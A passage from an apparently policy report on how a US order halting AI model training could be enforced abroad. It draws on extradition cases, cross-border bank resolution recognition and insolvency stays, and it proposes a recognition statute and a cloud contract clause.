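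Halting an AI model would be much harder legally than the operation against Emotet. Hacking and extortion are crimes in all the countries that took part in that operation, so each police force was enforcing its own law. Training an AI model is lawful in Britain and the Netherlands, and a developer with good lawyers would go to court within hours to get its machines back, which the people behind Emotet never did. If the London staff had knowingly used the model to break into other companies' computers, British police could investigate an ordinary computer crime and the treaty would work far better. But the Secretary of Commerce would want the model stopped before it was used that way.

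## Extraditing developers who defy an order

If American prosecutors could not have the London machines seized, they could still ask Britain to extradite the engineers for trial in the United States. The two countries' current extradition treaty dates from 2003, and each country extradites its own citizens to the other. But Britain will not extradite anyone for conduct that is not a crime under its own law, and a contested case usually takes years.

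### From charge to surrender

Prosecutors first need a U.S. criminal charge, which on a weekend could be a complaint sworn before a magistrate judge. By Saturday they might have evidence that the London staff had read the order and had not stopped.

In urgent cases, a British judge can issue a provisional arrest warrant before the full American request arrives, and the treaty then gives the Americans 60 days to send it. Since the end of 2020, British police have also been able to arrest people wanted by the United States and a few other trusted countries without going to a judge first, once the National Crime Agency has certified the foreign request. This power covers only conduct that could bring at least three years in prison under British law.

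The remaining steps are much slower. The Home Secretary certifies the full request and sends it to Westminster Magistrates' Court. A district judge decides whether the conduct is an extradition offence, whether any legal bar applies and whether surrender would breach the engineer's human rights. The Americans need only enough evidence to justify an arrest, not a conviction. If they succeed, the Home Secretary normally has two months to order surrender and can refuse on only a few grounds, such as a risk of the death penalty. The engineer can then seek permission to appeal to the High Court and, in some cases, the Supreme Court. Many suspects spend this time on bail.

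### Which bills create a crime

The AI Kill Switch Act creates no crime, so only the FRONTIER Act could support an extradition request. Its criminal clause covers anyone who wilfully violates a halt order or wilfully "directs, induces, or procures" a violation, which would include an executive who told the London staff to continue. It adds a fine of up to $1 million per violation to the possible prison term. Each day counts as a separate violation only for the civil penalty, so it is less clear how many crimes a month of forbidden training would amount to.

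In September, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill with harsher penalties that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The Office of Sen. Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* gives a maximum of 20 years in prison for anyone who violates or tries to get around the pause or the ban, and compares this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. If the United States asked Britain to extradite someone for unauthorised work on nuclear weapons, the conduct would also be a crime in Britain, but Britain has no such law for AI.

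If Congress passes none of these bills, prosecutors will have to rely on older statutes. Wilful breaches of American export controls, or of orders under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, can already carry 20 years in prison. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026. The FRONTIER Act, if passed, would probably remove this option.

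### Price-fixing and the missing British crime

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the dual criminality requirement to an American regulatory crime in 2008. Ian Norris, the former chief executive of the British engineering company Morgan Crucible, faced charges in the United States of fixing prices between 1989 and 2000 and of obstructing the investigation. The court refused to extradite him for price-fixing. The summary in Inner Temple Library's *Norris v Government of the United States of America* (2008) explains that cartels were not illegal under English law in those years unless they involved something worse, such as dishonesty or deception. Parliament later created a cartel offence, which *Going stateside* (Richmond, 2008) dates to June 2003, after the period of Norris's alleged price-fixing.

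The judges asked whether Norris's alleged conduct would have been a crime under English law, and did not require the American and English offences to have the same elements. On that approach, a judge would ask whether the London engineers would have committed a crime by ignoring an equivalent British order. At present they would not. If Parliament made it a crime to defy such orders, British ministers probably would not need to have issued a matching order against this developer, because the judge could imagine a British order in place of the American one. But the crime would have to exist when the engineers acted, so a statute passed on the Monday could cover later training but not the weekend's.

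The engineers could also argue that they did all their work in Britain. When conduct takes place outside the requesting state, the Extradition Act 2003 requires the judge to decide whether British law would punish equivalent conduct outside the United Kingdom. American lawyers could reply that the London work had intended effects in the United States, which English courts have sometimes accepted as conduct there. But it would be safer for Parliament to word the new offence so that it covered conduct abroad, such as that of someone in Virginia who defied a British halt order.

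The Lords let the obstruction charges against Norris proceed because obstructing a comparable English investigation would be a crime. The UK Supreme Court rejected his last appeal in *Norris v Government of United States of America* (2010), more than three years after the High Court's first ruling, which the law reporters at ICLR date to January 2007. Britain extradited him the month after the Supreme Court ruled, and an American jury convicted him of conspiring to obstruct justice. According to the law firm WilmerHale's note *Destruction of Documents May Constitute Grounds for Extradition to United States* (2008), hiding evidence could justify extradition even when the main charge could not. London engineers who deleted the training logs to mislead investigators would therefore also risk extradition.

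### Sanctions charged as fraud

American prosecutors can also look for a charge that the other country recognises. In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, at the request of the United States. The case arose from American sanctions on Iran that Canada did not share, but the charge was fraud. According to Lawfare, the Americans alleged that in 2013 Meng misled the bank HSBC about Huawei's relationship with Skycom, a company on whose board she had served. They alleged that this exposed the bank to fines for breaching the sanctions.

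Meng's lawyers argued that the case was really about the sanctions, Courthouse News reported. In May 2020 Associate Chief Justice Heather Holmes rejected that argument, holding that the alleged conduct would have been fraud if it had happened in Canada. In a later ruling, quoted on the page for *United States v. Meng* (2020), the Supreme Court of British Columbia described the sanctions laws as part of the "factual matrix" of the alleged fraud. The sanctions were the reason a lie about Skycom could cost the bank money, but Canada did not have to enforce them.

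Something similar could happen with a halt order. Suppose the engineers told the Dutch cloud provider that the Secretary of Commerce had lifted the order, and the provider left its machines running and became liable for American fines. Prosecutors could charge the engineers with fraud for the lie, rather than with defying the order. English law also punishes dishonest false statements made for gain or to expose someone to loss, so the charge would have a good chance of meeting the dual criminality requirement. Prosecutors could not use this charge against engineers who openly defied the order, so those engineers would be harder to extradite than ones who concealed their defiance, even though the concealed training may be no more dangerous.

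It also matters whether the developer itself obeys the order. If head office obeyed and withdrew the staff's permission to use its machines, anyone who carried on could be committing unauthorised access under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, and American law has a similar crime. That would be a fairly ordinary hacking case, but the charge is not available in the Friday example because head office has not withdrawn its permission.

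Meng's case still ended without extradition. China detained two Canadians shortly after her arrest, and its relations with Canada deteriorated. In September 2021, after nearly three years, she reached an agreement with American prosecutors that deferred the charges, and the United States withdrew its request. She flew home before the Canadian court decided whether to commit her for surrender, and China released the two men.

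### Other reasons to refuse

Even with a matching crime, the London engineers could argue that any trial should be in Britain. A British judge can refuse extradition when much of the conduct happened in the United Kingdom and extradition would not be in the interests of justice. In 2018 the High Court used this "forum bar" to block the extradition of Lauri Love, an Englishman whom American prosecutors accused of hacking government computers from his home. It also found that extradition would be oppressive because of his health. If a judge applied the forum bar to the engineers, the United States would lose the extradition, but British prosecutors could still charge them under the same British law that satisfied dual criminality.

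The treaty excludes political offences, such as treason, but breaking a safety order would be hard to present as one. The engineers might do better to argue that Washington was punishing them for their political opinions, which is a separate bar to extradition in British law, but they would need evidence. Kim Dotcom, the founder of the file-sharing site Megaupload, similarly argued in New Zealand that the American prosecution had "improper purposes", but the court rejected this, according to RNZ's *Decision to extradite Kim Dotcom ruled legal by High Court* (2025).

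Human rights objections to extradition often concern the likely sentence. In *Dotcom v Minister of Justice & Anor* (2026), the New Zealand Court of Appeal approved a test under which a sentence prevents surrender only if it would "shock the conscience" of properly informed New Zealanders. The justice minister had expected Dotcom to receive at least 30 years in the United States, compared with 12 to 15 in New Zealand, and still ordered his surrender. The court added that Dotcom could not rely on the lighter sentences two co-accused had received in New Zealand. British courts also set a high threshold, so a ten-year sentence for defying a halt order would be unlikely to stop an extradition.

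The FRONTIER Act might create a different problem, because under it the validity of a final order "may not be reexamined" in an action to enforce it. If American judges applied this to prosecutions, an engineer could go to prison without being able to argue at trial that the order was unlawful. A British judge would refuse extradition only if the trial would be flagrantly unfair, and probably wouldn't find it so, because orders can be challenged separately in Washington. Congress could remove the doubt by letting criminal defendants challenge the order at trial.

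An engineer's nationality could matter more than any of this. Neither Germany nor France extradites its own citizens outside the European Union, though Germany makes an exception for international courts. The Netherlands sends its citizens abroad for trial only if they can serve any sentence at home. A French engineer in London could avoid extradition to the United States by taking a train to Paris, though France might still prosecute if the engineer's conduct were a crime under French law.

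### Fourteen years of appeals

Dotcom's case is the extreme example of delay. New Zealand police arrested him in January 2012. The American charges included criminal copyright infringement, racketeering and wire fraud. In New Zealand, a court decides whether a suspect is eligible for surrender, and the justice minister then decides whether to go ahead. The dispute over Dotcom's eligibility lasted until November 2020, when the country's Supreme Court ruled that he could be surrendered on most of the 13 charges. The minister ordered his surrender in August 2024, almost four years later. Dotcom challenged that decision too, and lost in the High Court in September 2025 and in the Court of Appeal on 1 July 2026.

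Kim Dotcom was still on bail in July (Pal, 2026, *Kim Dotcom loses latest appeal against extradition to US from New Zealand*). He has since applied for leave to appeal to the Supreme Court (Courts of New Zealand, 2026, *Kim Dotcom v Minister of Justice and Commissioner of Police*). His two co-accused resolved their cases sooner. They offered in 2022 to plead guilty to equivalent New Zealand crimes, the United States agreed to drop its extradition request for them, and a New Zealand court sentenced them in June 2023.

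American authorities took Megaupload offline within a day by seizing its domain names at the time of the arrests, without first having to extradite Dotcom. Enforcing a halt order would need a similarly direct measure against the London machines, which extradition does not provide.

Few people can spend as much on lawyers as Dotcom, and most cases end sooner than his. But extradition can take years even between close neighbours. Australia asked New Zealand to extradite a man accused of a 2014 assault in Perth. A district court found him eligible in April 2023, the High Court reversed that in June, and the Court of Appeal restored the case in February 2025. In 2026 the Supreme Court held that delay made him ineligible for surrender, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Supreme Court finds man ineligible for surrender under Extradition Act*.

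### The European Arrest Warrant

EU countries made surrender much faster by settling most of these arguments in advance. Under the European Arrest Warrant, in use since 2004, judicial authorities deal with one another directly and ministers take no part in the decision. For 32 categories of crime, including fraud, computer-related crime and sabotage, the court that receives a warrant does not check dual criminality if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least three years in the issuing country. A country generally cannot refuse to surrender someone for trial just because they are its citizen, but it can insist that they return to serve any sentence.

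The court should decide within ten days if the person consents to surrender and within 60 days if not. In recent years the process has taken an average of roughly three weeks with consent and two months without it. The gap between Norris's two hearings in Britain's highest court was many times longer. The faster process depends on unusual trust between countries that share human rights rules and a court, and judges still sometimes refuse surrender because of poor prison conditions.

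Defying an AI halt order is not on the list. EU governments could add it by unanimous decision, or a prosecutor might try to classify it as computer-related crime. If either succeeded, and a French halt order bound engineers in Amsterdam and French law made defiance a serious crime, France could have them surrendered within weeks, even without an equivalent Dutch crime. The United States is outside the system. Britain left it at the end of 2020 and now has a similar arrangement with the EU that lets countries refuse to surrender their own citizens. Two months is also longer than a provisional halt order lasts.

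### Whether the threat would stop the staff

Supporters of criminal penalties can reply that the threat of extradition only has to deter people from defying the order. Most AI engineers have well-paid careers, and many will want to work in or visit the United States. A pending charge could remain open for decades. During that time they could not safely travel through any country willing to arrest them for the Americans, and future employers would know about the case. Engineers would also have to serve any prison sentence themselves, whereas a company can treat fines as a business expense.

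Such threats can work even where extradition would fail. In July 2006 American police arrested David Carruthers, the British head of the online bookmaker BetOnSports, as he changed planes in Texas on his way from London to Costa Rica. Online betting was legal in Britain, so a request to extradite him would have faced the same objection as the price-fixing charge against Norris. Several gambling companies listed in London left the American market that October, within days of a new law against processing payments for online bets. The law was probably the main reason, because it cut off their revenue, but the arrest had shown their executives that they could no longer travel safely through American airports.

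In the Friday example, the engineers who matter most are the least likely to respond to the threat of extradition, because they have already read the order and decided to continue. They may believe that the order is unlawful, that the danger is imaginary, or that finishing the model will make them rich enough to accept never visiting America. Criminologists have generally found that people respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity, and a London engineer with a good lawyer would learn that extradition for open defiance is currently unlikely. A training run that needs only a few people could continue even if the threat persuaded almost everyone else to go home.

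Arrest is the only part of extradition fast enough to matter here. If Britain had a matching crime, arresting the engineers could interrupt the work within a day, because they could not restart a failed training run from a police cell. The machines would keep running, though, until something went wrong or someone switched them off, and a judge might release the engineers on bail on Monday. A judge could ban them from going near the data centre, but colleagues who had not been charged could take over.

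If the London staff defied an order, extradition might punish them years later, but they could finish the model in weeks. Criminal penalties would therefore help mostly before an order is issued, by making engineers reluctant to join a project that might defy one. To deter engineers in Britain this way, the United States would need Parliament to create a matching crime in advance.

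## How foreign bank resolutions are recognised

Extradition can take years, but some financial laws are meant to give a foreign official's order effect within days. When a large bank is failing, its home authorities often take control after markets close on Friday and try to finish before markets reopen on Monday. Regulators call this takeover and restructuring "resolution". The authority can move deposits to another bank, cancel shares, briefly stop trading partners from ending their contracts, and write down the bank's debts or turn them into shares (a "bail-in"). In many countries it can do this at home without a court order. But large banks have property and contracts all over the world, so the order also has to work abroad. A halt order on an AI developer would need the same speed and reach, and bank resolution is the closest existing model for it.

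### What the statutes require

In the 2008 crisis, most governments could only rescue a failing global bank or let it collapse. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), a forum of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, responded in 2011 with the Key Attributes, a standard for resolution laws. The standard isn't legally binding, but most of the countries involved have brought their laws into line with it. Better Regulation's *Legal framework conditions for cross-border cooperation* (2024) reproduces Key Attribute 7, under which the law should "empower and strongly encourage" each authority to cooperate with foreign ones. A country may still act alone if cooperation fails and its financial stability is at risk.

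The European Union's *Directive 2014/59/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) sets rules for recognising the resolution of banks from outside the EU. Article 93 allows the EU to negotiate cooperation agreements with other countries, and Article 94 applies where those agreements do not. If the bank has a substantial presence or assets in several member states, their authorities try to agree on whether to recognise the foreign resolution. If they cannot agree, each decides for its own country. An authority that recognises the resolution can then deal with the bank's local assets and stop its trading partners from ending their contracts, as long as the bank keeps paying what it owes under them.

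Article 95 lets an authority refuse recognition if it would damage financial stability, cost the state a significant amount, treat local creditors worse than similar creditors in the bank's home country, or conflict with national law. The authority can also refuse if it needs to deal with the local branch itself, which Article 96 lets it do even if the home country has done nothing.

The British rules are in section 89H of the Banking Act 2009. When a foreign authority notifies the Bank of England of a resolution, the Bank must recognise it, recognise part of it, or refuse, and the Treasury must approve the decision. The foreign action qualifies only if its objectives and expected results are "broadly comparable" to those of a British resolution. If it qualifies, the Bank can refuse only on grounds much like the EU's, although the last one covers only breaches of the Human Rights Act. The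 Bank can't refuse simply because it would have handled the failure differently. Cull (2026) explains in *Being ready for cross-border resolution*, a Bank article, that a recognised foreign action has the same legal force as one of the Bank's own decisions.

Section 89H sets no deadline, and the Bank has used it only once. Ukraine bailed in its largest lender, PrivatBank, over three days in December 2016. PrivatBank had no operations in Britain, but it had borrowed $595 million through four English-law loans, and the bail-in needed British recognition to bind those lenders in an English court. Ukraine applied in 2017, according to Concorde Capital's *Bank of England recognizes Privatbank bail-in* (2021), and the Bank agreed on 14 May 2021. The only completed British case thus took about four years, though Cull points out that there was no time pressure because the request came after the bail-in.

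The Bank of England stressed in *PrivatBank Bail-in* (2021) that recognition was not an endorsement of Ukraine's action and was not meant to affect legal challenges there. A similar rule for halt orders would let British ministers give effect to an American order without vouching for all the evidence behind it.

### Recognition by contract

A country cannot make other countries recognise a resolution carried out under its own law. In the United States and Japan, courts decide whether to recognise a foreign resolution, and they may be slower and less predictable than a regulator. The FSB's *Principles for Cross-border Effectiveness of Resolution Actions* (2015) therefore described contract terms as critical until countries had passed suitable statutes.

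Article 55 of the EU directive requires banks to include terms in their foreign-law contracts that recognise the resolution authority's powers. If a German bank issues bonds under New York law, for example, the buyers must agree in the contract that German authorities may write the bonds down. An American judge can then enforce that contract without having to enforce a German order. Banks could not get this term into every contract, and in 2019 the EU relaxed the requirement for cases where it was impracticable.

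Derivatives contracts needed a different term, because a bank's trading partners may want to end them at once and seize collateral when the bank enters resolution. That could destroy the bank before the authorities have finished. Many resolution laws impose a stay of a day or two on ending contracts, but a stay under German law might not bind an American fund whose contract is under English law. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body, wrote a protocol under which each signatory agrees to respect the stays that apply to the others. Eighteen of the largest banks signed it in 2014. American bankruptcy law lets derivatives traders end their contracts while most other creditors have to wait, so the signatories also agreed to limits on ending contracts with a healthy subsidiary on the grounds that its American parent had gone bankrupt.

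The banks signed under pressure from their regulators, but investment funds had less reason to give up useful rights. In 2017 American regulators required the largest banks to include the stay terms in their contracts, so anyone who wanted to trade with those banks had to accept them. Schwarcz (2014) argued that statutes would work better than contracts, and one reason is that a contract binds only the people who agree to it.

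### Novo Banco in the English courts

In *Goldman Sachs International v Novo Banco SA* (2018), the UK Supreme Court considered how far an English court must follow a foreign bank resolution. In July 2014 a Luxembourg company, Oak Finance, lent about $835 million to the Portuguese bank Banco Espírito Santo under an English-law contract. A month later, Portugal's central bank transferred much of the failing bank's business to a new bank, Novo Banco. The transfer appeared to include the Oak loan. In December, however, the central bank decided that the loan had never been transferred, because Portuguese law did not allow the transfer of debts owed to large shareholders of the old bank. Goldman Sachs and other investors, who had taken over Oak's rights, sued Novo Banco in London.

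They argued that the English court should recognise the August transfer but disregard the December decision. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this. EU law required British courts to give bank reorganisations the same effect they had in their home country, and in Portugal the December decision was binding unless a Portuguese court set it aside, even though a challenge was already under way there. Novo Banco therefore did not owe the money, and the English court had no jurisdiction over the bank.

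A private lender lost a claim worth hundreds of millions of dollars in London because of a foreign official's decision. The court was applying a directive that Britain had to follow as an EU member, and did not relax the public-law rule for foreign regulators in general. According to AlixPartners' *Will the Bank of England's recognition of Ukraine's PrivatBank bail-in*, bail-ins of English-law debt by EU countries now have to go through the same recognition process as Ukraine's.

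The directive has limits even within the EU. A Spanish customer of the same failed bank sued Novo Banco and won in the first court. Portugal then decided retroactively that the liability had stayed with the old bank. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-504/19* (2021) that Spain could not recognise that decision unconditionally if it ended the customer's lawsuit and called the earlier judgment into question. Doing so would breach legal certainty and the right to an effective remedy. According to Agence Europe's *Banco Espirito Santo resolution, EU Court of Justice clarifies cross-border application*, the same court later ruled that measures can take effect in Spain even if Portugal failed to publish them properly, but that the people affected must have a reasonable time to appeal after learning of them.

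These rulings matter for a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, which American courts could not fully review at first. A Dutch court would probably want to know how the developer could challenge the order, but it would not necessarily have to wait for the challenge to finish. Such challenges can take a long time. *Novo Banco Bondholders Lose Pilot Case as Portugal Keeps EU Court Door* (Antigua.news, 2026) reported that investors were still losing cases in Portugal over Novo Banco's bonds in May 2026.

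### Two bank failures in March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender to technology companies, failed on Friday 10 March 2023. Customers of its British subsidiary withdrew £2.9 billion that day, about 30 percent of the subsidiary's deposits. American officials told the Bank of England in the afternoon that they were closing the parent. The Bank announced that it intended to put the subsidiary into insolvency, but by Saturday evening a sale looked possible. HSBC had bought it for £1 by 7:00 on Monday.

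The timing almost matches that of the Friday halt order, and the British authorities solved the problem before the working week began. But they did not need to recognise an American order, because the subsidiary was a British company and the Bank could use its own powers over it. German authorities likewise used their own powers over the German branch. These examples of matching action show how quickly an ally can act when it already has the power and a strong reason to use it. Britain had a strong reason because insurance covered less than 5 percent of the subsidiary's deposits, and many of the technology companies that banked there could not have operated for long without their money.

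Credit Suisse came closer to testing recognition. The Swiss bank operated in more than 50 countries and had issued some of its bail-in bonds under English law. The FSB's standard calls for every global bank of this importance to have a crisis management group, in which regulators from the home country and the main host countries meet regularly to plan for the bank's failure. Britain runs three of these groups and takes part in 18 more. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, began intensive meetings of the Credit Suisse group in the summer of 2022. It gave members English translations of its draft order so that they could prepare to recognise it, and sent them a near-final version on Saturday 18 March 2023. The Bank of England was preparing to announce its own decision at the same time as the Swiss.

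Switzerland did not go through with the resolution. On the Sunday, UBS agreed to buy Credit Suisse with government support. The Swiss authorities feared that a bail-in would alarm already unstable markets. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, also did not want Switzerland to be the first country to close a global bank, according to BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023).

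The FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) concluded that the resolution of Credit Suisse could have gone ahead and that the foreign authorities had been ready to support it. The FSB was partly judging its own system, so its account of the remaining legal risk is more telling than this favourable conclusion. A bail-in would have turned Credit Suisse bonds into shares. American securities law treats this as a sale, which the bank would have had to register unless an exemption applied. The rule covers bonds held by American investors, even those issued under foreign law. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does not confirm exemptions in advance, so Credit Suisse would have had to rely on its own lawyers' opinion. FINMA expected its plan to comply, but SEC staff thought a bank would struggle to prepare the necessary disclosures over a weekend.

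Months of joint planning did not solve this problem, which came from a law unrelated to recognition. The FSB's *2024 Resolution Report* (2024) identified the most plausible exemption, but its *2025 Resolution Report* (2026) still described cross-border bail-in as a challenge and announced a new task force on it. No country has yet recognised the resolution of a global bank over a weekend.

### Why a halt order would be harder

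Parliament could not make section 89H work for halt orders just by replacing the word "bank" with "AI developer". The Bank of England can assess whether a Ukrainian bail-in is broadly comparable to a British one because Britain has its own bail-in law, with similar aims and safeguards. But Britain has no equivalent regime for halting AI models, so Parliament would have to create one or define in detail which foreign halt orders qualified for recognition.

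A bank resolution also needs less enforcement once it is recognised. The Bank's recognition of the PrivatBank bail-in was enough to end the lenders' claims under English law. A halt order has to stop people and machines, so if the London staff ignored a recognised order, the British authorities would still need an injunction, the police or access to the power supply.

A bank's managers are also in a weak position to resist, because the bank needs a licence and often emergency loans, and a resolution authority can replace its managers. The FRONTIER Act does not let the Secretary of Commerce take over a developer. If it did, new managers at head office could withdraw the London staff's access to the developer's machines and use its rights as owner to replace the British subsidiary's directors, although an English court might treat the developer as a front for the US government.

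Host countries have an obvious interest in an orderly bank resolution, because their own payments and lending may depend on it. They can also see that a bank is failing when depositors withdraw billions of pounds in a day. A dangerous AI model could harm Britain as much as the United States, but British ministers might see only the cost of closing a data centre until something goes wrong. The machines that could run a copied model are also harder to trace than a bank's contracts, because regulators can ask the bank for a list of its contracts and the laws that govern them, but no authority has a complete list of those machines.

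Crisis management groups would be the easiest part to copy. The FSB's latest report covers 29 global banks, and far fewer companies train the most advanced AI models. A group for each developer could keep lists of its data centres, cloud contracts and emergency contacts, and exchange draft orders in advance. The members could start with a non-binding agreement, but they would need confidentiality rules. The EU directive allows authorities to share confidential information about banks with foreign counterparts only if those counterparts have equivalent duties to protect it.

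### Drafting a recognition law

A British statute recognising foreign halt orders could begin with a list of countries whose orders qualify. It should require each order to name the model, state the danger and come from an authority with a legal power comparable to one in Britain. The government would also need a way to remove a country from the list. Bank law has a precedent for this. According to the notes to the *Banking Act 2009* (2009), Britain's Russia sanctions regulations have, since December 2022, excluded the Bank of England's duty to decide whether to recognise foreign resolutions, presumably for sanctioned banks.

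The most important addition would be a deadline. A qualifying order could take effect as soon as the British authority receives it and lapse after 72 hours unless a minister confirms it. Bank reorganisations already take effect automatically between EU countries, although those countries share a court and much of their banking law. In the Friday example, the London site would have to stop at about 22:00 that evening, and ministers would have until 22:00 on Monday to examine the evidence.

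The grounds for refusal could follow the Banking Act. A minister might refuse because hospitals or other essential services depended on the model, because the order treated British companies worse than their American competitors, or because recognition would breach human rights. As with banks, the list should be exhaustive, so that a minister could not refuse for commercial reasons on a pretext. Recognition would end when the foreign order expired or a court in the issuing state cancelled it. The developer should be able to challenge recognition quickly in Britain, but the halt should remain in force during the challenge.

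The statute would also have to let officials enter a site and disconnect machines. It would have to make defying a recognised order a crime, partly to satisfy the dual criminality requirement.

### Drafting a cloud contract clause

A contract clause could work sooner, at least for rented machines. It might read:

> Within two hours of receiving a certified copy of a halt order from a listed authority, the provider shall suspend all computing used to train or run the named model, wherever the machines are and whatever law governs this contract. The provider shall preserve stored copies of the model and prevent their transfer. While the order is in force, the customer may not claim damages for the suspension or seek an order to restore service.

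This goes further than a clause that only lets the provider suspend service. Like the ISDA protocol, it removes the conflict between a foreign order and a contract under local law. It would need an exception for essential services and would have to fit with other rules on technology contracts. For example, a bank might depend on the halted model, and the FSB has published guidance on keeping banks' IT services running during a resolution.

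The provider might still ignore the clause, and it is unclear who could then enforce it. The developer would not want to. If the contract gave the US government a right to sue, an English court might apply the public-law rule anyway, as the Australian court did in *Spycatcher*. It would be safer for regulators in the receiving state to require the clause and penalise providers that broke it.

Developers would have a reason to avoid providers that used the clause, just as investment funds had a reason to avoid the stay terms. American regulators overcame this in 2017 because the funds had little choice but to trade with the largest banks. A few American companies dominate the cloud market, so the same approach could cover much of the world's rented computing power. In the Friday example, this approach would stop the rented Dutch machines.

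## How insolvency stays take effect abroad

Judges regularly give effect to foreign insolvency orders, sometimes on the day they receive the request, although no country has yet recognised the weekend takeover of a global bank. When an ordinary company files for bankruptcy in the United States, a legal freeze called the automatic stay begins at once, before any judge has looked at the case. Creditors may not sue the company, seize its property or enforce most claims against it. Without the freeze, the quickest creditors would take what they could and the business might collapse. Large companies have property in many countries, so governments needed a way to respect one another's freezes.

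### The Model Law and Chapter 15

Many countries use the Model Law on Cross-Border Insolvency, a template for national legislation that the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in 1997. UNCITRAL counts 62 states that have based legislation on it, including the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea. China, India, Germany, France and the Netherlands are not on the list, although some of them recognise foreign insolvencies under other rules. Adoption can be slow. Australia published a proposal in 2002 and passed its law in 2008 (Hall & Wilcox, *UNCITRAL Model Law on Cross-Border Insolvency continues to be adopted*, 2025).

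The American version is Chapter 15 of the Bankruptcy Code, reproduced in the US Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* (2007). The "foreign representative", who is in charge of the foreign insolvency, applies directly to an American bankruptcy court without going through either government. The application needs a certified copy of the decision that opened the foreign case, an English translation and a list of any other foreign proceedings. The judge may presume that the documents are genuine. If the application meets these conditions, the judge must recognise the foreign case "at the earliest possible time" and does not have to decide whether the foreign court was right to open it. South Korea's version has a firmer deadline of one month, according to the Seoul Bankruptcy Court's *Procedures of Cross-Border insolvency cases*.

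The effect of recognition depends on the company's "centre of main interests", roughly the place from which its managers run it. The court presumes that this is the registered office unless there is evidence to the contrary. DLA Piper's *SDNY Bankruptcy Court grants provisional chapter 15 relief to US entities* (2025) describes a 2025 case in which a New York judge found that three companies registered in New York, Delaware and Oregon had their centre in Canada. A case in the country of the company's centre is a "main proceeding", and recognising it automatically applies the American stay to all the company's property in the United States. If the case is elsewhere, the judge decides what help to give.

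Creditors could seize a lot of the company's assets while the judge considers the application for recognition, so the court can grant temporary relief as soon as the representative files. The representative must show that the company's assets or its creditors urgently need protection, and must meet the usual standards for an injunction. The judge can also require a bond to cover losses. The three companies with their centre in Canada obtained temporary relief while the court was considering recognition.

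A judge may refuse help that would be "manifestly contrary" to American public policy, but courts read this exception narrowly. A federal appeals court has limited it to cases where the foreign procedure is unfair in a way that extra safeguards cannot cure, or where recognition would severely damage a constitutional or statutory right.

### Hanjin's ships

South Korea's Hanjin Shipping, then the world's ninth-largest container line, applied for court protection in Seoul on 31 August 2016. The court froze creditors' claims that day and opened formal proceedings on 1 September. But Hanjin had about 140 ships around the world, and its unpaid suppliers could ask local courts to "arrest" them, or hold them as security for a debt. Hanjin therefore sought recognition of the Korean proceedings in more than 30 jurisdictions, according to Clifford Chance's *Hanjin collapse washes up on Australian shores*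 (2016).

The table counts the days from the Korean order of 1 September to the first protection in each country. The Japanese date comes from Mondaq. According to Seward & Kissel, Hanjin's lawyers said Britain and Japan had both granted recognition by the first American hearing, but a Singapore judgment described the Japanese case as still pending three days later.

| Country | First protection | Days | What the court did |
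|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 5 September | 4 | Recognised the Korean case and ordered a stay |
| Britain | By 6 September | 5 at most | Recognised the Korean case |
| United States | 6 September | 5 | Ordered an interim stay, then widened it on 9 September |
| Singapore | 9 September | 8 | Ordered an interim stay on the day of the application |
| Australia | 23 September | 22 | Protected one ship that day, but recognised the case only on day 71 |
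| China | None | – | Had no procedure for recognising the case |

Like the Friday halt order, Hanjin's American application came just before a weekend. Hanjin filed it on Friday 2 September, before a holiday weekend, and got a hearing on the Tuesday. Thirteen of its ships were waiting outside American waters. The judge ordered that nobody could arrest them if they came in, but they could not leave until the court had heard the suppliers' objections. None came in, and one turned around. On 9 September the judge let the ships leave after unloading and told the suppliers to claim in Korea. In *Decision and Order with Respect to Motion of Maritime Lienholders for Reconsideration* (2016), the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of New Jersey explained that arrests would have violated the Korean freeze and left other companies' cargo stranded.

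In *Re Taisoo Suk (as foreign representative of Hanjin Shipping Co Ltd)* (2016), the Singapore High Court relied on its inherent powers because Singapore had not yet adopted the Model Law. The court considered how closely Hanjin was connected to Korea, whether the Korean process was fair to foreign creditors, and whether there was any strong reason to refuse. Lawyers for some of the affected parties attended the hearing but had not had time to get instructions. Their clients could still object at a later hearing.

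Ships that creditors had already arrested were harder to protect. The Singapore order did not cover the *Hanjin Rome*, which creditors had seized before the application, and the American order similarly left out the *Hanjin Montevideo*. In late September, Shipping Today & Yesterday listed three ships under arrest in China, two at Ningbo and one at Yantian. Ports or terminal operators were holding two more, at Ningbo and Xingang, without court orders. Creditors eventually had Hanjin's ships in China sold one by one, according to *Maritime cross-border insolvency in China*. Clyde & Co's *Hanjin Shipping update* warned that ships were at risk in the Middle East because courts there did not recognise foreign bankruptcy orders.

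The stays could not supply the cash Hanjin needed. On 9 September the company could pay to unload only four of the thirteen ships bound for American ports. The Korean court gave up on the rescue in February 2017.

### Digital assets and missing people

A recent cryptocurrency case was closer to a halt order because it concerned something that people can copy or move within seconds. In 2023 hackers stole funds from Multichain, a service for moving digital currencies between networks. Multichain's liquidators in Singapore later applied to a New York bankruptcy court. The Block's *New York judge grants relief to Multichain liquidators* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the judge ordered Circle, which issues the digital currency USDC, to keep three of the hackers' accounts frozen. The accounts held about $63 million. The liquidators did not have to find the hackers, because Circle could block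 the accounts itself. A cloud provider has similar control over the machines it rents out, but nobody has such control over a copy of a model on the London staff's own hardware.

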